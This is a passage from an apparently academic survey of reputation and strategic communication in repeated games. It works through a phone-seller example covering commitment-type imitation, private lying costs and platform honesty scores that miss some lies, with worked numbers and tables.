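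The buyer also needs a reason to stay generous, since she would rather refuse every bad phone. If she stops being generous, the seller can exaggerate for a time while she takes its word. This favours the seller, so it has no reason to end the period early. Kivinen and Kuzmics give the everyday example of a customer who wants honest advice from a shop and may have to pay a little extra or sometimes buy something that isn't quite right. The seller could also exaggerate a little from the start, with the buyer knowing this but acting as though she believed every word.

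The objection has less force against Best and Quigley's model, where each buyer comes only once. A seller caught lying can try to persuade the next buyer to trust it, but that buyer can't promise that later buyers will trust it too. Without that promise, the seller has no future trust to protect and would lie to the next buyer as well.

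## A sender who imitates a more honest type: Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, and Pei

With a complete public record, the phone seller in the base game averages at most 0.3 sales per round, half of what it would earn with commitment. That ceiling assumes that buyers know exactly what the seller wants. Suppose instead that buyers think the seller might be a commitment type that mechanically calls 40 percent of bad phones good. They would follow this type's advice, because it lies slightly less often than the 3/7 they tolerate. The type would then average 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58 sales per round. Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, proved the theorem that protected the restaurant's payoff in Cripps and colleagues' example. It implies that a sufficiently patient strategic seller in the base game earns nearly 0.58 or more in every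 equilibrium, even if buyers think the commitment type is very unlikely.

### How copying a type earns trust

In *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) sketches the argument for a type that never randomises. Suppose buyers give a probability of 0.1 to a seller that always tells the truth, and a strategic seller decides to copy it. A buyer ignores the message "good" only if she expects the seller to admit a bad phone with a probability below 4/7. If she expects this and the seller does admit a bad phone, its reputation rises by at least 75 percent under Bayes' rule. Four such admissions take the reputation from 0.1 to at least 0.94. A fifth is impossible because it would take the reputation above 1, so buyers can distrust this seller at most four times when the phone is bad. With a starting probability of 0.001, the limit is twelve. Buyers only need to expect the seller to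 act like the honest type, and may never conclude that it is one.

If the commitment type lies 40 percent of the time, no single report tells buyers much, but Fudenberg and Levine's theorem still applies. If a seller keeps copying the type, buyers will very probably forecast its behaviour accurately in all but a limited number of rounds, and that number doesn't depend on the seller's patience. The table applies Gossner's 2011 bound, which Luo and Wolitzky also use, to the base game with a starting probability of 0.1.

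| Commitment type's lying rate | Sales per round from copying it, once trusted | Upper limit on the average number of bad phones over which buyers distrust the seller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 1,370 |
| 0.42 | 0.59 | 15,300 |

Buyers may learn faster than this in a particular equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In the third row, 1,370 bad phones correspond to almost 2,000 rounds. For a seller with a discount factor of 0.999, the first 2,000 rounds carry about 86 percent of the total weight, so a guarantee of 0.58 afterwards is worth little. The last row takes even longer, because buyers need a very long record to tell a lying rate of 0.42 from one just above 3/7.

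The theorem also needs short-run receivers. Wolitzky explains that a long-lived receiver may suspect that the sender will stop being honest once she starts to trust it, and she can't rule this out from honest reports sent while she is ignoring them.

### Reputation as an inventory

Fudenberg and Levine work out what a seller would earn by copying the more honest type. In equilibrium, the seller must earn at least that much, but it may behave quite differently from that type, because one extra lie gains a sale and hardly changes a settled belief.

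Mathevet and colleagues wanted to know what the seller does, and were puzzled by how it could earn so much. Buyers still can't check its randomisation, so each lie must still lose it one later sale, and this requirement limited the seller to 0.3 in the game without hidden types.

Their answer is that the seller's best possible future payoff depends on its reputation. Without hidden types, that payoff is the same after every round, so buyers can make the seller indifferent between lying and honesty only by giving it a worse future after a lie. With a commitment type, admitting a defect improves the seller's reputation and so raises the best payoff it can get. Mathevet and colleagues compare reputation to an inventory that the seller builds up by admitting defects and runs down by lying. The seller later recovers what it loses by giving up a sale today, whereas a period of distrust hurts both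 the seller and the buyers.

### One round with a reputation of 0.5

Let the commitment type lie about 40 percent of bad phones, and let the seller's reputation for being this type be 0.5. Both types call every good phone good. If the strategic type lies at rate ℓ, the buyer expects an overall lying rate of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5ℓ. She buys as long as this is at most 3/7, which gives

ℓ ≤ (3/7 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.457

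The strategic seller can therefore lie at a rate slightly above 3/7 and keep the buyer's trust, because the other type lies a little less often.

Suppose it does lie at this maximum rate and the phone turns out to be bad. The commitment type would have lied with probability 0.4, and the buyer expected a lie with probability 3/7. After a lie, the reputation becomes

0.5 × 0.4 / (3/7) = 0.467

After an honest admission, the reputation rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.6 / (4/7) = 0.525. It stays at 0.5 if the phone is good. The same calculation gives these results for other reputations.

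| Reputation | Highest lying rate that buyers tolerate from the strategic type | Reputation after a lie | Reputation after an honest admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.432 | 0.093 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.457 | 0.467 | 0.525 |
| 0.8 | 0.543 | 0.747 | 0.840 |
| 0.9 | 0.686 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
| 0.952 | 1 | 0.889 | 1 |

Buyers would follow the message "good" at any reputation above about 0.952, even if they expected the strategic type to lie about every bad phone.

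A seller who lies here loses only a few points of reputation, rather than all of it as Sobel's enemy does, because the type it is imitating lies too.

### Three regions of reputation

The table shows how much lying the buyers would accept, which can differ from how much the seller lies. Mathevet and colleagues combined proofs with computer calculations for many combinations of patience, prior and commitment type, and focused on the sender's best equilibrium. They found that the sender's behaviour in it depends on which of three ranges its reputation falls in.

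When its reputation is low, the strategic seller lies at the highest rate buyers tolerate. The drop in reputation after a lie loses it less than one future sale, too little to make it willing to tell the truth. Buyers have to add a punishment, such as the spells of distrust in Best and Quigley's trust cycles, and these spells waste sales.

In the middle range, if buyers expected the strategic type to lie at the highest rate they tolerate, a lie would lower the seller's reputation enough to lose it more than one future sale, so it would never want to lie. If buyers expect fewer lies, the strategic type's reports resemble the commitment type's more closely, and the seller's reputation moves less. The lying rate settles where a lie loses the seller exactly one future sale. Buyers then strictly prefer to follow the seller's advice and don't have to punish the seller beyond lowering its reputation,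 so no sales are wasted.

When its reputation is at its highest, the strategic seller lies about every bad phone, and buyers still believe it. Mathevet and colleagues mention Toyota's safety recalls and Volkswagen's emissions scandal as anecdotal evidence that firms relax their standards after their popularity peaks.

A reputation of 0.952 is necessary for this behaviour but not sufficient. If buyers expected the strategic type to lie every time, a single admission would convince them that the seller was the commitment type, and it could then sell every phone from the next round on. The seller gives up that opportunity only if lying already earns it almost as much. With a discount factor of 0.98, the top range begins where the seller's best payoff reaches 0.98 sales per round. A seller with a reputation of 0.96 is below that range, so it still admits some defects, even though buyers would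 tolerate any number of lies.

Like Bénabou and Laroque's adviser, the seller behaves naively when its reputation is very high. At lower reputations its strategy is adaptive, and in nearly all of the calculations it lies more often as its reputation rises. Mathevet and colleagues report that their model, unlike Bénabou and Laroque's, usually has no equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the current reputation. After a lie at a low reputation, for instance, a public lottery can decide whether buyers punish the seller.

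### A very patient seller lies at close to 3/7

As the discount factor approaches 1, the middle range expands to cover almost all reputations. Mathevet and colleagues proved that the strategic seller's lying rate then approaches 3/7, the ideal rate under commitment, at every reputation except those extremely close to 0 or 1. For any fixed number of early rounds, a patient enough seller will lie at almost exactly this rate, and buyers will follow all its advice. A seller that adjusts its honesty to its reputation can therefore behave much like one with a fixed rule.

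Surprisingly, this happens even when the commitment type lies at a rate well below 3/7. If it lies about only 20 percent of bad phones, a very patient strategic seller still lies about nearly 43 percent of them.

The proof starts from the fact that one sale is a tiny share of a patient seller's whole future payoff, so the seller's best payoffs after an admission and after a lie must be almost equal. But the two reports move the seller's reputation by a noticeable amount, so its best payoff must be nearly the same at almost every reputation.

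Suppose that the expected lying rate were clearly above 3/7 at some high reputation. Buyers who expect more lies give the seller more credit for each admission, so the seller could keep its reputation near that level while lying more often, and earning more, than it could at a low reputation. This contradicts the previous step. The advantage would disappear only if the lying rate climbed steeply enough with reputation, but Mathevet and colleagues show that the climb would have to keep getting steeper, which can't continue. The result assumes that a patient seller's lying rate rises with its reputation. Their calculations confirmed this assumption for all but one combination of parameters, where they suspect a computing error.

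The seller's payoff depends on the type it imitates, even though its behaviour hardly does. The seller is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so any sequence of lies and admissions earns it the same payoff. Mathevet and colleagues therefore calculate the payoff from a convenient sequence, in which the seller admits a defect whenever its reputation is below the starting level and lies otherwise.

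With a commitment type that lies at 0.4 and an expected rate of 3/7 from the strategic type, each lie multiplies the odds that the seller is the commitment type by 0.4/(3/7) = 0.933. Each admission multiplies them by 0.6/(4/7) = 1.05. These changes cancel out if the seller lies about 41.4 percent of bad phones, since

0.933^0.414 × 1.05^0.586 ≈ 1

The seller then averages 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.414 = 0.59 sales per round, slightly more than the commitment type's 0.58.

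In equilibrium it lies a little more often than this, so its reputation tends to decline and eventually disappears, as Cripps and colleagues' theorem implies. If the commitment type lies at a rate of 0.4, the two types are hard to tell apart, and the decline is slow enough for a patient seller to ignore. If the commitment type lies at a rate of 0.2, buyers learn faster, and even an extremely patient seller earns only 0.51.

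Buyers gain almost nothing from this. At a reputation of 0.5, they face an overall lying rate of about 41 percent and make the right choice 71 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if they never buy.

### The danger of copying a type that lies too much

Mathevet and colleagues found that imitating a type as close to the ideal as possible can be a serious mistake for a seller with any given degree of patience, even though these payoffs suggest doing so.

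Two sellers who lie at almost the same rate produce almost the same record, so an honest admission barely improves either one's reputation. If the commitment type lies at a rate of 0.2, an admission can raise the strategic seller's reputation by at most 40 percent of its current level. That maximum falls to 5 percent at a rate of 0.4 and to 1.5 percent at 0.42. The next table shows how many admissions a seller with a reputation of 0.5 must make, without lying, before buyers would tolerate lying with probability 1.

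| Commitment type's lying rate | Best payoff for an extremely patient seller | Fewest admissions needed, from a reputation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.59 | 14 |
| 0.42 | 0.60 | 46 |

Below the top range, telling the truth is always one of the seller's best choices, so we can calculate its payoff as if it admitted every defect until it reached that range. Until then, it sells only the good phones, an average of 0.3 per round. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a commitment type that lies at a rate of 0.4, the seller's average payoff would be at most 0.39, even if it could sell every phone after 14 admissions. With a type that lies at a rate of 0.42, its average payoff would be barely above 0.30, which is what a seller with no reputation to build earns.

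Mathevet and colleagues proved that this happens at any discount factor below 1 if the type is close enough to the ideal. Almost the whole range of reputations then falls into the wasteful low region. In one set of calculations, sellers with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95 did better copying a type that lied at a rate of 0.2 than one that lied at a rate of 0.3, at every reputation up to 0.85. Copying the 0.3 type, which is closer to the ideal, was better only at higher discount factors.

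They also consider a seller that first announces which of several commitment types it is. A strategic seller must announce each type some of the time, because if it never announced one, buyers would fully believe that announcement and the seller would want to switch to it. Strategic sellers imitate more useful types more often, which lowers the reputation that comes with announcing those types until all announcements are equally good for the seller. At moderate levels of patience, strategic sellers can therefore claim to be a fairly honest type more often than they claim to be a type that lies at nearly the ideal rate.

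All these results rely on buyers interpreting the record correctly. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) lets short-run players be unsure how the signals they see relate to the long-lived player's behaviour. If they are even slightly too sceptical that commitment explains those signals, the benefit of reputation can vanish. A patient strategic player then earns no more than in the game without hidden types, which would be 0.3 in the base game.

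### Sellers who dislike lying: Pei's model

One may also doubt that anyone would mechanically lie about 40 percent of bad phones. A perfectly honest type is easier to imagine, but imitating it is much less useful to a strategic seller, because the first lie reveals that the seller is not that type. Pei (2023), in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, points out that if no commitment type randomises, a patient strategic seller still can't earn more than 0.3.

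Every seller in Pei's model is strategic rather than mechanical, but a false recommendation carries a psychological cost c, which differs from seller to seller and which buyers can't observe. A sale is worth 1 to the seller. In the main case all costs are below 1, so every seller would recommend a bad phone if buyers believed the recommendation.

If buyers knew the seller's cost, the seller could earn at most 0.3. The type with the highest cost in the population can't do better even when costs are private, because no other type is more trustworthy and worth imitating. All the others can. Let C be the highest cost and p the probability of a good phone. The highest equilibrium payoff of a very patient seller with cost c approaches

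p × [1 + (C − c) / (2p + C(1 − 2p))]

In the base game, p = 0.3. The table shows what this means for a seller who doesn't mind lying at all.

| Highest lying cost in the population | Best payoff of a seller with no lying cost | Share of rounds in which buyers trust that seller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 81% |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 97% |
| close to 1 | 0.60 | nearly 100% |

The formula follows from two limits. First, in the rounds when buyers trust the seller, it can lie about at most 3/7 of bad phones on average, because a patient seller can't fool buyers about its general behaviour for long. Second, the highest-cost type must not be able to earn more than 0.3 by copying another type's strategy.

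Suppose the highest cost of lying is 0.5. A seller without lying costs earns 0.6 per round while buyers trust it and 0 while they don't. The highest-cost type would earn only 0.45 per trusted round from the same behaviour, because it would bear the cost of lying in 30 percent of them. In the remaining rounds, the strategy requires the seller to call every phone good, even though buyers ignore it. These lies would cost the highest-cost type 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 per round and the other seller nothing. With trust in 81 percent of rounds, the highest-cost type gets exactly 0.3 from copying, while the seller without lying costs gets 0.49. Lying in the untrusted rounds makes the strategy less attractive to copy, so buyers can trust the seller more of the time.

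The probabilities of the different types don't appear in the formula. A rare type takes longer to imitate convincingly, but a very patient seller gives little weight to the delay. As the highest cost approaches 1, every type's best payoff approaches what it could earn with commitment, even though buyers always know that any seller would rather deceive them than keep a promise.

### Why nobody can use the ideal mixture all the time

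Pei proved that in equilibria that come close to these best payoffs, no type, not even the highest-cost one, behaves like a commitment type that lies at a rate of 3/7 in every round. Each type reaches some point in the game where it stops mixing honest reports with lies.

Pei's example has two types, with lying costs of 1 and 0. The type with cost 1 can't randomise between admitting and lying about bad phones in every round. If it did, it would have to be indifferent between the two each time, so lying about every bad phone for the whole game would be one of its best strategies and would earn it 0.3 per round. The type with cost 0 could copy that strategy and avoid the lying cost on the 70 percent of phones that are bad, earning 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 per round. This is impossible because even commitment would give it only 0.6.

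The seller's own preferences therefore can't produce a stationary strategy at the ideal rate, even if the seller is indifferent between lying and telling the truth in any single round. Pei constructs adaptive strategies. Play begins with a long phase in which buyers follow the seller's advice and both types sometimes lie, the low-cost type slightly more often. Each admission raises the buyers' belief that they face the high-cost type, and each lie lowers it. The equilibrium also limits how much the seller can profitably lie, and each lie uses up part of that limit.

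This phase ends when the seller has lied so often that its allowance runs out, or has made enough admissions that buyers are certain they face the high-cost type. After that, the seller can no longer lie and be believed. It alternates between honest rounds, in which buyers trust it, and rounds in which it calls every phone good and buyers ignore it. The low-cost type makes its extra profit in the first phase, which lasts longer the more patient the seller is. If the phase ends because the allowance runs out, buyers may never learn which type the seller is, since both types behave identically afterwards.

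### When some sellers would never want to lie

Pei also allows for ethical types, whose lying cost is at least 1 and who would rather admit a defect than lie to make a sale. If sellers can send a separate costless message, ethical sellers can identify themselves in the first round and then always tell the truth, earning 0.3. Other sellers have no reason to pretend to be ethical, because they can earn at least 0.3 in an equilibrium like those already described.

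Without the extra message, very honest types can get in the way. Let C again be the highest lying cost and let E be the lowest cost among ethical types. Pei proved that patient sellers with costs below 1 can get their commitment payoffs if and only if

C(E − 1) ≤ 2

If the only ethical type has a lying cost of 1.5, the left side is 0.75, and a seller without lying costs can earn nearly 0.6. Adding a type with a lying cost of 5 raises the left side to 2.5, and the seller can no longer earn nearly 0.6 in any equilibrium.

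Unscrupulous sellers profit only from lies they tell while buyers can't distinguish them from an ethical type, so the ethical type must sometimes lie too. It will lie only if the equilibrium makes honesty less rewarding for it. A type with a lying cost of 5 needs much better treatment, since almost any lie would leave it worse off than telling the truth and never making a sale. The type with a lying cost of 1.5 can copy the cost-5 type's more honest behaviour, which makes it less willing to lie.

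Pei describes the main result as a proof of concept, because equilibria of this kind are very difficult to construct outside this simple game. Luo and Wolitzky add that the commitment payoff is only one of many equilibrium payoffs in Pei's model, whereas Fudenberg and Levine's lower limit applies to every equilibrium. They also combine the two approaches in an infinitely repeated version of Morris's game, and find that a small cost of lying and some chance of the ideal commitment type are enough to secure the commitment payoff for a patient sender, where Morris found babbling.

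### A reputation for keeping one's word

A commitment type that lies at a particular rate makes sense only in a particular game. In *A reputation for honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) study a simpler trait that carries over from one situation to another. In each period, a patient player privately learns how costly its options are, then announces what it intends to do. A short-run opponent hears the announcement before the players act. The honest type always does what it announced, while the opportunistic type can do as it likes.

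The announcement is about the speaker's own future action, so later opponents can compare it with what the speaker did. Announcing the action also lets the speaker adapt to circumstances without seeming unreliable. Suppose a restaurant earns 2 from a customer, who orders only if she expects a careful meal, and that care costs the restaurant 0.5 on half of all days and 3 on the others. A reputation for always taking care would earn it an average of only 0.25 a day. With a reputation for honesty, it could promise care on the low-cost days and admit on the others that it won't take any, which would earn it an average of 0.75 a day.

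The working-paper version, *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020), gives conditions under which a patient player earns, in every equilibrium, at least the average of what it would get by committing to the best action in each situation. This requires opponents to be slightly uncertain about which actions are available to the player at the time.

An announcement can damage the speaker's reputation before anyone sees whether the speaker keeps it. If an honest restaurant promises care on half of all days and an opportunistic one promises it every day, the promise alone lowers a reputation of 0.5 to 1/3. Morris's unbiased adviser faced the same problem when saying "buy".

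## A seller with a posted honesty score: Arcaklioglu and Eksin's comparison of reporting rules

Arcaklioglu and Eksin model buyers who rely on a rating, as buyers on real platforms usually do. Mathevet and colleagues' buyers instead work out from every report how likely the seller is to be the more honest type. In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model, the seller has no hidden type, and trust is a public score between 0 and 1, which buyers read as the probability that the seller would admit a defect. The platform updates the score by a fixed rule but misses some of the lies.

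### A score that misses some lies

As in the base game, 30 percent of phones are good, and the seller always calls a good phone good. The score r follows the rule in the first section. It rises to (1 − ρ)r + ρ when the seller admits a phone is bad, falls to (1 − ρ)r after a detected lie, and stays at r if the phone is good or nobody detects the lie.

Here ρ is the speed of adjustment, and γ is the probability that somebody detects a lie. The examples below use ρ = 0.05 and γ = 0.3, the values in most of Arcaklioglu and Eksin's simulations.

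Suppose the seller lies about a constant share u of bad phones. A share 1 − u of bad phones then raises the score by ρ(1 − r) each, and a share γu lowers it by ρr each. The two effects balance when

r = (1 − u) / (1 − u + γu)

For example, if a seller admits the defects in 50 of every 100 bad phones and lies about the other 50, and 15 of those lies are detected, the platform records 50 honest reports and 15 lies. The score then settles near 50/65 = 0.77, although the true honesty rate is 0.5. The share of good phones affects only how fast the score moves, because good phones don't count toward it.

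The gap between the score and the true honesty rate is widest, at 0.29, for a seller that misreports 65 percent of bad phones. The gap disappears if every lie is detected. Errors in the score always favour the seller. In Bénabou and Laroque's model, noise also helps hide the adviser's lies, but an honest report can turn out wrong and damage the adviser's reputation.

### What each lying rate earns

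A buyer who takes the score at face value expects a lying rate of 1 − r, so her belief after the message "good" is

μ = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7(1 − r))

Whether she buys depends on her tolerance, which is what she gains by buying a good phone instead of passing it up, divided by what she loses by buying a bad one. A buyer with tolerance M buys if her belief is at least 1/(1 + M). In the base game every buyer has a tolerance of 1 and needs a belief of one half. Arcaklioglu and Eksin let tolerance vary from buyer to buyer, so sales rise smoothly with the score. If the median tolerance is M, the share of buyers who act on the message "good" is

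q = Mμ / (Mμ + 1 − μ)

When the median is 1, this share equals the belief, so if the score makes buyers 65 percent confident, 65 percent of them buy. The table gives the long-run results for this case.

| Lying rate | Rounds with message "good" | Posted score | Buyers who act on "good" | Share of "good" messages that are true | Rounds with a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 30% |
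| 0.25 | 47.5% | 0.91 | 82.5% | 63% | 39.2% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.77 | 65% | 46% | 42.25% |
| 0.75 | 82.5% | 0.53 | 47.5% | 36% | 39.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A naive seller, which lies about every bad phone, ends up in the last row. It still sells in 30 percent of rounds because 30 percent of buyers are tolerant enough to buy without information. A completely honest seller does no better because, although everybody believes it, it has few good phones to sell. A stationary seller that lies half the time sells about 41 percent more than either, and more than half of the phones it sells are bad.

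The gain would be even larger if all buyers had the same tolerance, as in the base game. They would all buy at any score of 4/7 or more. A seller could keep a slow-moving score just above that level while lying about nearly 71 percent of bad phones, and would sell in almost 80 percent of rounds, compared with at most 60 percent for a committed seller whose buyers understand its rule.

### Where the gain comes from

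Now suppose that buyers know the detection probability and correct for it. From a score of 0.77, they can work backwards to a lying rate of

(1 − r) / (1 − (1 − γ)r) = 0.23/0.46 = 0.5

Customers then believe that a phone called "good" is good with probability 0.46 instead of 0.65. Only 46 percent of them buy, so the seller makes a sale in 0.65 × 0.46 = 30 percent of rounds, the same as if it never lied.

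With a median tolerance of 1, the share of buyers who buy equals their belief, and correct beliefs must average 0.3. The seller therefore sells in 30 percent of rounds at any constant lying rate, even with commitment. Buyers who take the score at face value have an average belief of 0.4225, so the seller profits only because the score misleads them.

Against buyers who correct the score, the seller's best policy is to lie about every bad phone if the median tolerance is above 1, and never to lie if it is below 1. Arcaklioglu and Eksin proved that, when the score adjusts slowly, no more elaborate policy beats the better of these two, so the seller gains nothing by managing its score.

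The next table shows how the seller's best policy against face-value buyers changes with the detection probability, again for a median tolerance of 1.

| Probability that somebody detects a lie | Best lying rate | Posted score | Rounds with a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71% | 0.89 | 63.5% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 0.85 | 55.3% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.77 | 42.3% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 0.72 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 0.67 | 32.0% |
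| 1 | any | equal to true honesty | 30.0% |

(The best rate is exactly one half in the third row only because the detection probability happens to equal the share of good phones.)

Better detection lowers both the seller's best lying rate and the score the seller maintains. Each lie is more likely to damage the score, so the seller must give up more sales to keep it high.

The model assumes that somebody can detect a lie even if nobody buys the phone, for instance through an audit of listings. If only a buyer can discover the defect, detection is rarer, which raises the seller's payoff by 7 to 14 percent in Arcaklioglu and Eksin's calculations.

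### Three rules that respond to the score

A seller can also let its lying rate depend on the current score, which makes its strategy adaptive. Arcaklioglu and Eksin compare three such rules:

- Under the linear rule, the lying rate is r/α, where α is a number of at least 1 that the seller chooses once. The seller lies more as its score rises, and a larger α makes it more cautious.
- Under the threshold rule, the seller admits every defect while its score is below a cutoff τ, and lies about every bad phone once the score reaches τ.
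- Under the two-threshold rule, the seller admits every defect until its score reaches an upper level S, then lies about every bad phone until the score falls below a lower level s. It then starts rebuilding.

Under the two-threshold rule, the seller alternates between building and exploiting trust. The rule comes from inventory control, where a shop lets its stock fall to s and then orders enough to bring it back up to S. One might expect it to be the best of the three rules, since it lets the seller build up trust and then exploit a lot of it at once.

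In the example, the best linear rule has α = 1.54, which gives a lying rate of one half at a score of 0.77. The best single-threshold rule has its threshold at the same score, and the best two-threshold rule has both thresholds there. Once the score has settled, a seller using any of these three rules makes a sale in about 42 percent of rounds, the same as a seller that lies half the time regardless of its score.

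The threshold rule produces an average lying rate of one half, although it never prescribes that rate. When the score is near 0.77, an admission raises it by about 0.012 and a detected lie lowers it by about 0.038. Since only 30 percent of lies are detected, a lie lowers the score by about 0.012 on average, so the score stays near the cutoff only if the seller tells about one lie for every admission.

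Responding to the score helps the seller reach the right level and stay there. The table shows how many rounds a seller typically needs to get within 0.03 of the best score, and how much the score fluctuates afterwards.

| Rule | Rounds needed from a score of 0.1 | Rounds needed from a score of 0.95 | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant lying rate of 0.5 | 103 | 49 | 0.068 |
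| Linear | 67 | 39 | 0.056 |
| Threshold | 35 | 17 | 0.015 |

The threshold rule is fastest because the seller only builds trust below the cutoff and only exploits it above. This speed saves only a few sales. Starting from a score of 0.05, the seller loses about 11 sales relative to its long-run average while it builds up its score, compared with about 14 if it lies at a constant rate.

The seller's best score depends on how tolerant buyers are. With the detection probability and prior used here, a seller should never lie if the median tolerance is 0.3 or lower, and should always lie if it is above about 8.8. Between these values, the more tolerant buyers are, the lower the best score and the higher the best lying rate. At a median tolerance of 3, the best score is 0.47, which the seller maintains by misreporting 79 percent of bad phones. Under a linear rule, the lying rate never exceeds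 the score, so the score can't settle below 0.65, and the share of rounds with a sale is about 1.4 percentage points lower than under the threshold rule. At a median tolerance of 5, the difference is nearly 5 points.

### Why a cycle of building and exploiting adds nothing

Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove their main result for a limiting case in which the score adjusts very slowly. Each round moves the score so little that chance averages out, and the score follows a smooth path that depends only on the seller's lying rates. In the proof, they split each round's expected sales into the sales from holding the score at its current level and the value of the trust gained or lost.

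At a score of 0.77, lying about half of the bad phones holds the score steady and earns 0.4225 sales per round. If the seller lies about every bad phone instead, it earns 0.65, which is 0.2275 more, and with ρ = 0.05 its score falls by about 0.008 per round. If it admits every defect, it earns 0.195, which is 0.2275 less, and its score rises by 0.008. A hundredth of a point of score therefore has a price of about 0.28 sales, whether the seller is buying or selling. In general,

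expected sales = sales from holding the score steady − price of trust × expected change in the score

The exchange rate between sales and score is the same whether the seller gains or loses score, because at any given score, sales and the expected change in the score both vary in proportion to the lying rate. But the exchange rate depends on the score. A hundredth of a point is worth 0.14 sales at a score of 0.5 and 0.44 at a score of 0.9, because more buyers act on a lie when the score is high.

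Moving the score up and down between the two thresholds can't earn the seller more than holding it at the best level. The seller can't gain by building trust where it requires little sacrifice and using it where it yields more, because the score passes through every level between the thresholds in both directions. On the way down, the seller recovers whatever payoff it gave up at the same level on the way up. These amounts cancel over a complete cycle, leaving the average of what the seller would earn by holding the score at each level it passed through.

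A seller might build its score from 0.5 to 0.9 and then exploit it until the score is back at 0.5. If the score moves at its average speed, building takes about 46 rounds and brings 9 sales, while exploiting takes about 56 rounds and brings 33 sales. That makes 42 sales in 102 rounds, compared with 43 for a seller that holds its score at 0.77 throughout. The exploitation phase is very profitable on its own, but the low sales during building offset the gain. The difference between the two totals is so small that records from a real marketplace might not show clearly which policy was better.

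This argument covers every possible policy, including ones that randomise or depend on the whole history. In the slow-adjustment limit, the average over N rounds is at most

best payoff from holding one score + 2/(γρN)

The last term accounts for a seller that starts with a high score and runs it down. The seller can do this only once, so the term shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. In the example, the trust that comes with a score of 0.77 is worth at most 10 sales. A seller that knew it was about to leave the market would do best to start lying about every bad phone roughly 59 rounds before the end, gaining about 5 extra sales. Arcaklioglu and Eksin's seller cares only about its average over an unlimited future, so this gain doesn't matter to it. They leave the case of an impatient seller with a high initial score for later work.

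The proven limit is much weaker for scores that adjust at a realistic speed. It allows an additional margin proportional to ρ, and with the values used here, that margin is 0.39 sales per round, almost as large as the payoff. The simulations are more informative. When Arcaklioglu and Eksin computed the best possible policy numerically for ρ = 0.05, the threshold rule came within 0.2 percent of it at every tolerance they tried. The best two-threshold rules had thresholds at most 0.06 apart. Arcaklioglu and Eksin also cite a related result that service providers with inaccurate customer feedback either maintain a good reputation or never build one.

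### When cycles do pay

The phone seller in the basic model can switch between honesty and lying as often as it likes at no cost. Arcaklioglu and Eksin also tested what happens if each switch costs the seller something, perhaps because it has to change its marketing. The seller may then do better by waiting longer between switches, just as a shop with a fixed cost per order lets its stock run down before reordering. When a switch cost 0.005 sales or less, the two thresholds still coincided. At a cost of 0.01 sales, the best distance between them was 0.05. At 0.02 or more, it was 0.10, the widest they tried.

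Switching costs matter only to a seller that must be either completely honest or completely dishonest at any given time. A seller that can randomise avoids them by lying about half of its bad phones in every round, which keeps the score near 0.77 without switching.

A seller has a better reason to alternate between building and exploiting trust when demand is seasonal. It can build trust in a quiet period, when the sales it gives up are worth less, and use that trust to make more valuable sales later, so the gain no longer merely cancels out the loss.

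In the simulations, the value of a sale rose and fell in a regular wave. When it varied by 50 percent either side of its average and a season lasted 200 rounds, a cutoff that moved with the season earned 5.4 percent more than the best fixed cutoff. The gain was 1.3 percent with a season of 400 rounds and negligible with 1,000. In a long season, the seller would have to keep its score away from the best level for much longer to exploit the same swing in value. The seller did best when its score peaked a quarter of a season before the value of a sale did, so that it was already exploiting trust when sales were worth the most.

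### Rational buyers who see only a short record

Cycles also appear in Liu and Skrzypacz's (2014) model in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, though not because of switching costs or seasons. The buyers are fully rational, but each new buyer sees only the last few rounds of a long-lived seller's conduct. The seller may be honest by nature or opportunistic.

Suppose buyers can see the last three rounds, and the seller cheated two rounds ago. The current buyer knows that the seller is opportunistic, but she also knows that if it behaves well for two more rounds, the next buyer will see a clean record. The seller therefore has a reason to treat her well, so she can still do business with it. This reason grows stronger as the bad round gets closer to dropping out of view. Liu and Skrzypacz found that buyers in this position trust the opportunistic seller more as its record improves. They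 call this a "reputation bubble" because informed buyers profit from the growing trust at the expense of later buyers who can't see the earlier misconduct.

According to *Trust and Betrayals*, such cycles can go on forever because short memories keep restoring the uncertainty about the seller's type. Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model has no such uncertainty. A detected lie also fades from the score gradually. With ρ = 0.05, it keeps 95 percent of its weight after the next recorded report on a bad phone and 36 percent after twenty. Face-value buyers react the same way to a score of 0.77 whether it is rising or falling, although a seller that uses two thresholds is completely honest while the score rises and lies about every bad phone while it falls.

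In a model by Pei (2024), buyers see how many times a patient player took each action in the last K rounds, but not in what order, so they can't tell how soon a bad round will drop out of the record. Pei proved that in a broad class of games, the patient player can then secure nearly its commitment payoff in every equilibrium, however short the record. Buyers are certain to do nearly as well as possible only if K is below some cutoff, because a longer record gives them less incentive to punish the player. More information about the past can therefore make an outcome worse, as in Best and Quigley's model of a coarse rating, though here the buyers may lose.

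### Do buyers take scores at face value?

Arcaklioglu and Eksin assume that buyers take the score to be the seller's true honesty rate. The seller's whole gain depends on this assumption, but they don't derive it from equilibrium or explain how buyers come to believe this. To support the assumption, they cite evidence that online ratings are too high.

Some of that evidence concerns missing reports, which correspond directly to the undetected lies in the model. The Chicago Booth article *Making bid for more accurate eBay seller profiles* explains that an unhappy eBay buyer may say nothing because negative feedback takes effort and has led at least one seller to sue. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) likewise describes buyers as less willing to rate a bad experience than a good one. It draws on Nosko and Tadelis's *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, which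 used eBay data to document biased reputations.

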